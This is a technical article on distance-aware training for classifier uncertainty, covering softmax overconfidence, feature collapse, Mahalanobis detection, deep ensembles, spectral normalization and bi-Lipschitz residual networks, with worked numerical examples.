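# Distance-aware training with spectral normalization and bi-Lipschitz feature extractors

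## Why a classifier's confidence fails far from its training data

Distance-aware training is a family of methods for making a neural network's predictions less certain as its inputs become less like its training data. Most of the work concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input (usually an image) to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". If it was trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle and is given a photograph of a house number, it still divides its probability among those ten classes, and often puts nearly all of it on one. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. A warning would be useful in driving or medical diagnosis, where a second sensor or a doctor could take over.

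Distance-aware methods constrain the network during training so that distances between its internal representations roughly follow distances between inputs. They then estimate uncertainty from how far a new input lies from the training data, or from how sparse the training data are around it. The reason for doing this is that ordinary classifiers have two separate faults, one in the last layer and one in the layers before it.

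### What softmax measures

The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an input x into a feature vector f(x). The output layer then computes one number per class, the logit w_c · f(x) + b_c, with learned weights w_c and offset b_c. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives a probability for each class. The largest probability usually serves as the classifier's confidence.

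The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes there is one difference, and it is a linear function of the features. It is zero along a straight line, the decision boundary, and its size grows in proportion to the distance from that line. The training data determine where the line goes but are not used in the calculation after that.

Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and their features follow Gaussian distributions centered at (0,0) and (4,0), each with variance 1 in every direction. Bayes's rule gives the probability of A at a point (u, v) as 1 / (1 + e^(4u − 8)), which does not depend on v.

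| Features | Likelier class | Its probability | Distance to the nearer class centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 0.9997 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | tie | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0, 8) | A | 0.9997 | 8 |
| (10, 80) | B | above 0.9999999 | about 80 |

The point (0,8) lies eight standard deviations from the mean of the nearer class. Training features are about 10^14 times denser at (0,0) than at (0,8), so no realistic dataset would contain an example near (0,8). Softmax still gives (0,0) and (0,8) the same confidence because both lie two units from the boundary.

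The classifier has been fitted correctly. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax form, so 0.9997 is the correct probability for the predicted class if the input belongs to A or B. The problem is that an input far from the training data may belong to neither class.

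The last row of the table illustrates a theorem from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). The theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each one. A ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there on the logits change linearly. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit, so confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction. In the example, the exception is the direction straight up, parallel to the boundary, but confidence tends to 1 if that direction is tilted even slightly. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction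 called temperature scaling, does not help. A divisor of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.982 at both (0,8) and (0,0).

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values are bounded. For images, it therefore suggests a weakness in the form of the model but does not prove anything about a particular photograph. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute their scores from distances to stored points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. A distance-based output layer may still not be enough by itself, because it measures distances between features, and the features may no longer reflect how far the input was from the training data.

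### Feature collapse

The usual demonstration uses "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one per class. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a softmax network on this dataset and plotted its confidence across the plane. The network was fully confident everywhere except in a strip along the class boundary, which is also a result of the output layer. Plots of the features show the other problem. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) added a cluster of OOD points far from both crescents and found that an ordinary network mapped them close to the training points. The two-moons plots in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*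 (2024) also show OOD points that start in a separate area of the plane being mapped onto the class data.

This is feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to the same or nearly the same features. In another experiment from their 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues used two Gaussian blobs as classes and laid a grid of unrelated points over the plane. The trained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point far from both blobs landed among the features of a class.

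Ordinary training does not discourage feature collapse. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and gives an example with two variables. Both variables cluster around zero, and the label depends only on the sign of the first, apart from occasional noise. A feature extractor that discards the second variable loses no accuracy, but it gives the input (1, 1000), which is far from the training data, the same features as (1, 0). Collapse can even improve accuracy, because a class is easy to separate from the others when its varied members have similar features.

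No later step can undo feature collapse, because if f(x) = f(x′), every score computed from the features is the same for x and x′. The output layer and the feature extractor therefore need separate repairs. Liu and colleagues tested each repair alone on the two moons dataset. They first replaced the output layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose predictions become less certain away from the observed points. They then restored the ordinary output layer and constrained the feature extractor instead. In both cases, the model remained highly confident in some regions far from the data, and only the two changes together removed this confidence. This toy example shows that the two faults can occur separately, but how much each contributes in a large image network is harder to determine.

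### Two kinds of uncertainty

The point (2,0) in the table is uncertain for a different reason from (0,8). It lies between the classes, where examples of both occur. Its uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so more data would not reduce it. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) give sensor noise as the typical case in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*. Another example is a handwritten 3 that could pass for an 8. The uncertainty at (0,8) is epistemic because it comes from a lack of data, and labelled examples from that area would reduce it.

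The softmax output reflects the ambiguity at (2,0) but not the lack of training data near (0,8). Its values on unfamiliar inputs can also vary from one trained network to another. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained several networks on the same data and compared their softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability across the classes. Entropy was consistently high on ambiguous familiar inputs. On a given OOD input, it could be high, low or anywhere in between, depending on the network.

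The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and features and as epistemic under another. For example, the ambiguity in a blurred photograph is irreducible only if a sharper photograph is unavailable.

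### How researchers score uncertainty

To test OOD detection, researchers take a classifier trained on one dataset, run it on held-out images from that dataset and on images from another, and check whether the second group gets higher uncertainty. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The most common pairing in this literature is CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) against SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

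In 2021 van Amersfoort and colleagues reported that a model with a Gaussian process on unconstrained features had an accuracy of 93.6 per cent but an AUROC of 0.498 on this pair. The same kind of model with constrained features reached an AUROC of 0.959. The two versions also used different architectures (VGG-19 without the constraint, a Wide ResNet with it), so the difference cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

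A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. One detector that Lee and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.939, but it flagged only 54.5 per cent of the house-number images when its threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of the familiar images.

Calibration error (ECE), by contrast, measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 per cent of the predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, stress that calibration is independent of accuracy. In an extreme example from Liu and colleagues, a predictor that ignores its input and guesses at random according to the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. On ten equally common classes, it would always be 10 per cent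 confident and right 10 per cent of the time. Papers also usually compute ECE on familiar test images, which gives no information about the network's confidence on house numbers. A network can therefore easily have a good ECE and a bad AUROC.

### Deep ensembles, the usual yardstick

The standard comparison is with a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks by default. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the full dataset in a different random order, and the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. They found that training each network on a different resampling of the data, which is standard for other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse.

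Averaging alone mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The average probability of a cat is 0.5 both when two networks each give 0.5 and when one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, but the networks disagree only in the second case. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus a mutual information term, which is zero when the members all agree. Researchers interpret the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

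Mukhoti and colleagues compared a single Wide ResNet with an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10. The ensemble raised accuracy from 95.98 to 96.59 per cent, lowered ECE from 0.85 to 0.76 per cent, and raised AUROC against SVHN from 0.944 to 0.977. The gains shrink as more networks are added. In 2020 experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues, which used a smaller network, AUROC on the same pair of datasets was 0.906 for one network, 0.933 for five, 0.941 for ten and 0.942 for fifteen.

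The memory and computation an ensemble needs, both in training and in use, are proportional to its number of members. In the same 2020 work, one pass through the training data took 21 seconds for a single network and 105 seconds for an ensemble of five. The practical motive for single-network methods is to avoid this added memory and computation.

Ensembles can also fail, because agreement among networks is weak evidence when they all generalise alike. On the two moons dataset, the members of a deep ensemble learned nearly the same diagonal boundary, so they agreed confidently even far from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspected that members can differ more on richer image datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the gold standard, while rating three distance-aware methods (DUQ, DUE and DDU) as top-tier for OOD detection with little computation.

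### The Mahalanobis detector of 2018

Measuring distance in feature space did not begin with constrained networks. In 2018 Lee and colleagues took classifiers that had finished ordinary training and added a detector on top. They computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, which amounts to Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), the fitting of one Gaussian distribution per class to the training features. The score of an input is its negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance):

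M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

In the two-class example Σ is the identity matrix, so (0,0) scores 0 and (0,8) scores −64. This score clearly separates (0,8) from a typical member of A, which softmax did not. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean also matched softmax's accuracy, so a Gaussian model of the features was at least adequate.

The best results needed more than this formula. The detector first nudged the pixels of each test image slightly in the direction that raised its score, then scored the altered image; this widened the gap between familiar and OOD images. It also computed scores from features at several depths of the network and combined them in a weighted sum. To choose the weights and the size of the nudge, Lee and colleagues used a validation set with 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the very OOD dataset on which they would test.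 For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, they reported:

| Score | AUROC | House numbers caught (accepting 95% of familiar images) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| with pixel nudge | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| with several layers | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| with both | 0.991 | 96.4% |

Distance alone beat softmax, but the extra steps supplied more than half of the total gain. One of those steps, tuning on the OOD set, is a problem in practice because nobody has a sample of the OOD inputs a classifier will meet in use. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are familiar images altered to cause errors. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.991 to 0.955. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.984 to 0.844, which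 still beat softmax's 0.795 but by a far smaller margin than tuning on OOD images had.

Mukhoti and colleagues, whose own method fits Gaussians to constrained features, suspect that the plain distance needed so much help because ordinary training does nothing to keep OOD inputs away from the classes in feature space. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a different problem in later versions of the detector, which use only the features just before the output layer. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, these detectors are among the most effective available but also among the most erratic. With one network of 87.1 per cent accuracy, the detector let through 58.2 per cent of OOD images at the 95 per cent threshold, while with another of only 84.5 per cent accuracy it let through 31.3 per cent. In the poor cases, the lengths of the feature vectors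 varied far more than Gaussians with a shared covariance allow, and images with short vectors, including plain black ones, passed as familiar whatever they showed. Dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians improved detection consistently across 44 models, with no retraining.

### What is in dispute

If rescaling after training can repair so much, the case for constraining the network needs care. Methods with the constraint often score better than those without it, but they also tend to differ in architecture or output layer, which may explain the gain. There is also disagreement over whether distance from the training data is the right quantity to measure. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observe that, for the input (1, 1000), the extreme second value should raise an alarm if it is a medical measurement but not if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet,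 and the training labels are not enough to determine which it is. The constraint also requires a network to represent changes in the input that have no bearing on the label, which may reduce accuracy, and enforcing it takes computation.

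## How training can make feature distances follow input distances

To rule out feature collapse, a constraint has to hold for pairs of inputs. Distance-aware methods aim for the bi-Lipschitz condition. It requires two positive constants, L₁ and L₂, such that for every pair of inputs x and x′

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

where f is the feature extractor and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs.

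The upper bound limits sensitivity. Without it, faint pixel noise could move a familiar image's features far from those of the training data. The lower bound prevents collapse by keeping the features of distant inputs apart. The inputs (1, 1000) and (1, 0) from the earlier example are 1,000 apart, so with L₁ = 0.5 their features must be at least 500 apart.

The ratio L₂/L₁ determines which distance comparisons are guaranteed to hold in feature space. Multiplying every feature by ten would change both constants but not their ratio or which inputs look most distant. If an unfamiliar input is at distance D from some training point and a familiar one is at distance d, then in feature space the unfamiliar input is at least L₁D away and the familiar one at most L₂d. The unfamiliar input is therefore certain to remain more distant only if D is more than L₂/L₁ times d. A ratio of 1 would preserve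 every such comparison, and fewer are guaranteed as the ratio grows.

The condition also depends on what "distance between inputs" means. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argued that it usually preserves differences in meaning rather than raw pixel distance, because the upper bound suppresses reactions to meaningless pixel changes and the lower bound preserves reactions to meaningful ones. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues define the condition for any "suitable" distance, such as similarity of meaning between sentences. The training methods below have no access to such a distance and instead constrain the network relative to its numerical inputs, which for an image are pixel values. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of those values substantially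 without changing what the photograph shows, and the lower bound also applies to the original and shifted photographs.

### Penalizing the gradient

One way to encourage the condition is to add a term to the training loss. For a score F(x), the gradient ∇F(x) lists how fast F changes with each input coordinate, and its length is the fastest rate of change in any direction. The two-sided gradient penalty is

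λ · (‖∇F(x)‖² − 1)²

where λ sets its weight relative to the rest of the loss. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when F is either steeper or flatter than that. A one-sided penalty, which acts only on gradients longer than 1, would tolerate a completely flat F. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the two-sided form in their 2020 method, DUQ, with the sum of the class scores as F. Each training step then has to differentiate F with respect to the input, and afterwards differentiate the resulting penalty with respect to the weights.

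The penalty falls well short of guaranteeing that feature distances follow input distances. Training evaluates it only at certain inputs, so F may be flat or steep elsewhere, including where OOD inputs lie. The penalty also constrains only the length of the gradient. The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere and so incurs no penalty, but it gives (1, 1000) and (1, 0) the same value. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input coordinates, so any one score has 3,071 independent directions along which a small step leaves it unchanged to first order.

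Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty could make training deep residual networks unstable and seemed to over-constrain the model on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100. They instead constrained the weights directly, which required little change to the architecture or the course of training.

### Spectral normalization

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies an activation function a, which gives a(Wx + b). Adding b does not affect distances. The ReLU activation never increases them, because replacing negative numbers with zero cannot move two numbers further apart. Only W can increase distances, by a factor of at most its largest singular value, which is called the spectral norm. Limiting the spectral norm therefore limits the layer's Lipschitz constant.

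Computing all the singular values at every training step would be slow, so spectral normalization estimates the largest one by power iteration:

1. Take a vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by W and then by Wᵀ, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat step 2 as needed, then use ‖Wv‖ as the estimate.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. For example, suppose W triples the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 3. If v starts with equal coordinates, the estimate is 2.236 before any round, 2.984 after one and 2.9998 after two. Implementations usually carry v over from one training step to the next. Because the weights change little between steps, one round per step keeps the estimate close.

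Liu and colleagues compare this estimate, σ̂, with a chosen bound c. If σ̂ exceeds c, they replace W with cW/σ̂; otherwise they leave W unchanged. With c = 0.9 and σ̂ = 3, the example matrix is multiplied by 0.3, so it now scales the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.3. The estimate can never exceed the true norm, but if it is too low, the rescaled matrix can still have a norm above c. Stopping when the estimate is 2.236 would give a rescaled norm of about 1.21 instead of 0.9.

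The Lipschitz bounds of successive layers multiply. Two layers with a bound of 0.9 each have a combined bound of 0.81, and two with a bound of 2 each have a combined bound of 4.

Convolutional layers are harder to normalize correctly because their matrices are enormous. A convolution slides one small filter over the whole image, and the matrix for this linear map has a row for every output position. A common shortcut arranges the filter weights into a small matrix and normalizes that instead, but the small matrix has a different norm. For example, a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood has nine weights of 1/9, which form a single row with a norm of 1/3. The same filter leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged except at the edges, so its true norm is about 1. In general, the true norm of a 3 by 3 convolution that moves one pixel at a time can be up to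 three times the norm of the small matrix. Limiting the small matrix's norm to 0.9 could therefore allow a true norm of 2.7. A more accurate method runs power iteration on an image-shaped array, using the convolution itself in place of W and its transpose in place of Wᵀ.

Spectral normalization, even when exact, enforces only the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition. An all-zero weight matrix satisfies the constraint for every choice of c, but it maps all inputs to a single point. In the numerical example, rescaling slightly worsened the lower bound because it shrank the second coordinate along with the first.

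For some purposes an upper bound is enough. Suppose a new input is a distance d from the nearest training point, where the network's error is e. If the true function and the network have Lipschitz constants K and K̂, then the error at the new input is at most e + (K + K̂)d, by the triangle inequality. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive more refined bounds of this kind for networks that combine spectrally normalized layers with splines (smooth curves assembled from polynomial pieces). The user has to know a Lipschitz constant for the true function, which the training data cannot establish. Because the bound uses d directly, it grows with distance even if the features collapse. A method that computes distance from the features needs a lower bound as well.

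### How residual blocks supply the lower bound

The lower bound comes from the architecture. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so its output is h(x) = x + g(x). ResNets, the standard image networks in this literature, and Transformers, the usual networks for text, consist mostly of such blocks.

Let g have a Lipschitz constant of α, with α below 1. For two inputs x and x′,

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

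The second bracket has length at most α‖x − x′‖. If it points the same way as the first, the two lengths add up to at most (1 + α)‖x − x′‖. If it points the opposite way, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the first bracket, which leaves at least (1 − α)‖x − x′‖. All other directions fall in between, so

(1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − x′‖

The condition on α is essential. At α = 1 the correction could be g(x) = −x, which sends every input to zero.

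Since each block's output is the next block's input, the factors multiply. After n blocks the constants are L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ. Liu and colleagues state this result for networks whose features have as many dimensions as their inputs. For ten blocks it gives:

| α for each block | Most that distances can shrink (L₁) | Most that distances can grow (L₂) | L₂/L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
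| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | about 6 trillion |

The ratio grows roughly as e^(2αn) for small α, so a network twice as deep needs about half the α to keep the same guarantee.

### What so loose a guarantee is worth

At α = 0.5, an unfamiliar input is guaranteed to stay farther away than a familiar one only if it started more than 59,049 times as far away. Pixel values have a fixed range, so useful image comparisons are unlikely to meet this requirement. Even the factor of 7.4 at α = 0.1 is large for photographs.

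These are worst cases, and a trained network may do much better. If each correction moves two inputs apart at right angles to their existing difference, a block with α = 0.5 multiplies their distance by √1.25, and ten blocks multiply it by about 3. Stretching all pairs by the same factor would do no harm. The theorem does not determine where a trained network will fall between the extremes.

There is some reason to expect distances to shrink too much, because training can reward collapse. In the two-variable example, where only the sign of the first variable matters to the label, suppose every block uses the correction g(x₁, x₂) = (0.5x₁, −0.5x₂), which has α = 0.5 exactly. Ten blocks multiply the first variable by about 58 and divide the second by 1,024. The input (1, 1000) ends up at about (58, 0.98) and (1, 0) at about (58, 0), so two inputs that were 1,000 apart are now less than 1 apart.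 Meanwhile, the typical members of the two classes, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), have gone from 2 apart to about 115. The network satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition, but an uncertainty score based on plain feature distance would rate (1, 1000) as familiar.

A Mahalanobis score, however, would still flag (1, 1000). It measures each direction in units of the training data's spread, and the training values of the second variable have also shrunk by a factor of 1,024. This rescaling cannot help if the network collapses a direction completely. A positive L₁, however small, therefore preserves some information about distance, though using it may require the right output layer. In a nonlinear network, the distortion can vary across the input space, so one set of spreads may not correct it everywhere.

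Behrmann and co-authors used the same constraint in 2019 to build invertible residual networks, whose input can be recovered from the output. To recover x from y = x + g(x), one starts with a guess for x and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(x). Each replacement multiplies the error by at most α, so at α = 0.5 ten rounds reduce it at least 1,024-fold. Liu and colleagues follow Behrmann and co-authors' recommendation to enforce the limit on g with spectral normalization. Invertibility means that no information is lost in exact arithmetic, but it does not guarantee that distances are still informative, as the ten-block example above, which is invertible, shows.

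### Where real networks leave the theorem

The proof covers a network that keeps the same number of dimensions throughout and consists only of blocks with α below 1. The classifiers in this literature differ from that network in several ways.

**Fewer features than inputs.** A 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers. The most common network in these experiments, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, outputs 640 features. No continuous function can map a full 3,072-dimensional region into 640 dimensions without giving some different inputs the same features, so L₁ must be zero for the region as a whole. The network first expands the image to 163,840 numbers and still has 40,960 before its last pooling step. Only that step brings the count below 3,072, by averaging each of 640 channels over an 8 by 8 grid.

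Liu and colleagues reply in the 2020 paper that approximate distance preservation is possible even after a large reduction in dimension. This is true for suitable sets of points. For example, a random projection can roughly preserve the distances among a finite set of points in far fewer dimensions. Unlike a random projection, however, a trained feature extractor selects the directions that help separate the classes, and an OOD input may differ from the training data mainly in other directions.

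**Downsampling.** Image networks reduce the resolution at several stages. The blocks that do this have outputs of a different shape from their inputs, so they compute P(x) + g(x) instead of x + g(x), where P is a linear map that often reads only every second pixel in each direction. If two inputs differ only in pixels that P skips, P contributes nothing to the distance between their outputs, and the proof no longer gives a positive lower bound. Invertible networks avoid this problem by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which lowers the resolution without discarding any values.

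Batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and scales the result by a learned multiplier. If spectral normalization halves the weights of the convolution just before this layer, the standard deviation of the convolution's output also halves, and the division restores the original scale. The rescaling therefore has almost no effect on the function the network computes. Bounding how much the network can stretch distances also requires limiting the batch normalization layer, whose own stretch factor is the learned multiplier divided by the standard deviation. With a multiplier of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that factor is 10.

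Transformers are built from residual blocks, but many of those blocks contain attention layers, which replace each token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so capping the weight matrices does not cap the Lipschitz constant. For example, if there are two tokens, the numbers 0 and t, and every weight matrix is 1, a small change in the token at 0 changes its output by t²/4 + 1/2 times as much. That factor is 25.5 for t = 10 and about 2,500 for t = 100. Transformers normalize their tokens, which keeps t from growing freely, but the relevant bound is then no longer the c of spectral normalization. Input distance is also measured between the vectors that represent the words, so it may be a poor guide to differences in meaning between sentences.

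The rescaling rule works for any positive bound c, including values above 1, and Liu and colleagues treat c as a setting to tune on validation data. They consider strict distance preservation impossible, because the network reduces dimension, and probably undesirable. A very tight bound pushes each block towards returning its input unchanged, which limits what the network can learn. They recommend raising c until the network is expressive enough.

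The theorem gives no positive lower bound once α reaches 1. With c = 6 and one weight matrix in each block, a block could compute g(x) = −x and map every input to the same point. The upper bound for ten such blocks is 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. A network trained this way may preserve distances quite well, since limiting the weights can discourage extreme behaviour without ruling it out, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it. Tuning c on familiar validation images does not restore the guarantee, because a network can be accurate or well calibrated on those images and still collapse distances elsewhere.

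Ataei and colleagues report that SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, can show feature collapse on large datasets despite its spectral normalization. This is unsurprising given the departures described above.

### The low-frequency reply

The case for residual networks can rest on a more limited result than the original theorem. According to Liu and colleagues, Smith and co-authors showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, convolutional residual networks approximately preserve distances for the low-frequency part of an image, which is what remains after blurring away the fine detail.

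A simple form of downsampling shows why frequency matters. Let a layer replace each 2 by 2 group of pixels with its average, and compare two changes to an image:

- Brightening every pixel by 0.1 also raises every average by 0.1. The output has a quarter as many pixels, so the distance between the original and the altered image halves.
- Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.1, in a checkerboard pattern, changes the input by exactly the same distance. Each group contains two raised pixels and two lowered ones, so the averages do not change, and the distance falls to zero.

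Halving the distances for all broad, smooth differences between images does no harm, because the ratios between those distances stay the same. Downsampling can therefore discard many dimensions and still preserve comparisons between the large-scale contents of images.

This answers the objection about dimension better than the original proof does, and it fits the usual benchmarks fairly well. A house number and a photograph of a horse differ in layout and colour, and much of that difference survives blurring. The answer is less reassuring when the unfamiliar part is a hairline crack, a fine texture in a medical scan or a new kind of sensor noise. The final pooling step also blurs severely, because it averages each channel's 8 by 8 grid down to one number. Information about layout survives only if earlier layers have already encoded it in those averages.

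The low-frequency result does not make pixel distance meaningful either. A change in lighting is almost entirely low-frequency, so a network that preserves low-frequency distances will preserve differences in lighting even if the label has nothing to do with lighting.

### Appending the raw input

There is a much simpler way to obtain a lower bound. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes models that predict quantities such as how much of a video someone will watch. Their feature extractor consists of three spectrally normalized layers that narrow to 64 features. Such layers have no lower bound of their own, so the models append the raw input x to the learned features f(x) and pass the combined vector φ(x) = [f(x), x] to the output layer. By Pythagoras's theorem,

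‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖x − x′‖²

The combined features can never be closer together than the inputs, so L₁ is at least 1. If f has Lipschitz constant K, then L₂ is at most √(1 + K²). Residual blocks are unnecessary, and the combined features must have at least as many dimensions as the input.

This satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition without improving the learned features. If f sends every input to the same vector, the first term on the right is always zero, and φ preserves distances perfectly, with L₁ = L₂ = 1. These are the best possible constants under the condition, even though f has learned nothing.

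What the lower bound then buys depends on the output layer. In the 2026 paper this layer is linear, with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. If S is the covariance matrix of that distribution, the epistemic uncertainty at x is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). For an input at distance d from the nearest training point, the paper proves that this uncertainty is at least

λ_min · (L₁d − R)², provided that d ≥ R/L₁

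where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of S and R is the length of the longest training feature vector. Beyond the distance R/L₁ the guaranteed uncertainty grows with the square of the distance. Within that distance, as the paper's proof acknowledges, the bound is trivial, since it reduces to the fact that a variance cannot be negative.

That excluded region can be very large. Since φ(x) contains x, R is at least the length of the longest training input. For example, if images have 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the training set includes one in which every value is 0.9, then R is at least about 50. With L₁ = 1, the guarantee applies only to images at least that far from every training image. Only a completely black image is that far from the bright one, so if the training set also includes a darker image, which would be closer to black, the guarantee covers no possible image. Subtracting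 the average image from all inputs would reduce R, but the bound would still not cover inputs at moderate distances.

The proof has this limitation because a linear output layer responds to the length of the feature vector, which is its distance from the origin rather than from the training data. For example, if there is one input variable, the training points are spread evenly over −10 to −8 and 8 to 10, and f is constant, the model is ordinary linear regression. Its epistemic uncertainty is lowest at 0, which is 8 units from the nearest training point, even though the features preserve distance exactly. A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel would be uncertain at 0, but with a constant f it would be working on the raw input and would not need a neural network.

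Appending the input may still improve predictions. On KuaiRec, a dataset of short-video viewing, it lowered one model's negative log-likelihood (a penalty for assigning low probability to the outcomes that occurred) from 1.404 to 1.372 and its calibration error from 0.017 to 0.012. The paper attributes the gain to recovering information that the spectral constraint had removed from the features. The same change lowered the negative log-likelihood of a model without the Gaussian output layer from 1.405 to 1.394, so part of the benefit probably has little to do with uncertainty. These figures come from held-out data in the same dataset, so they do not measure whether the extra coordinates help the model recognize unfamiliar inputs.

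## The argument that uncertainty should grow with distance, and DUQ

Preserving distances is useful only if uncertainty should depend on distance. Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that it should, using a game in which an opponent tries to make a model's predictions look as bad as possible. DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues had published earlier that year, uses the same intuition and measures how far an input's features are from one stored point per class.

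### The safest prediction outside the training domain

Liu and colleagues divide all possible inputs into the domain, which is the region the training data came from, and everything outside it. For a chatbot that answers questions about the weather, the domain is weather questions, but users can type anything. The training data show how labels relate to inputs inside the domain, but Liu and colleagues assume nothing about the labels outside it. They therefore look for the minimax prediction, which is the set of class probabilities with the best score when the true label is whichever one makes that score worst.

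The score has to favour honest probabilities over all others. Calibration error does not, for the reason given earlier, but the Brier score does. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting the true class as 1 and every other class as 0, so lower is better. If there are K classes and the true one is k, the score is

Σⱼ pⱼ² − 2pₖ + 1

Outside the domain, the score is worst when the true class is the one with the smallest predicted probability. The smallest of K probabilities that sum to 1 is at most 1/K, and the sum of their squares is at least 1/K. The worst-case score is therefore at least 1/K − 2/K + 1, or 1 − 1/K. Only the uniform prediction, with 1/K for every class, achieves this score, because the sum of squares equals 1/K only when all the probabilities are equal. Choosing the true label at random cannot raise the worst-case score,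 since an average of scores cannot exceed the largest of them.

With ten classes, the uniform prediction scores 0.9 whatever the true label is. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores 0.009 if it is right and 1.81 if it is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about the labels and wants to keep the worst possible score low should therefore choose the uniform prediction. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of scores, which includes the logarithmic score used to train most classifiers.

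Inside the domain, they take the trained model's prediction as given. Nature's choices outside have no effect on the score inside, so the two parts can be solved separately and then combined:

p(y|x) = P(in) · p_model(y|x) + P(out) · 1/K

Here P(in) is the probability that x lies in the domain, and P(out) is 1 − P(in). The formula is meant to show that the best prediction depends on P(in), so a model with no estimate of P(in) cannot be relied on to make that prediction. The formula is not meant as a practical algorithm.

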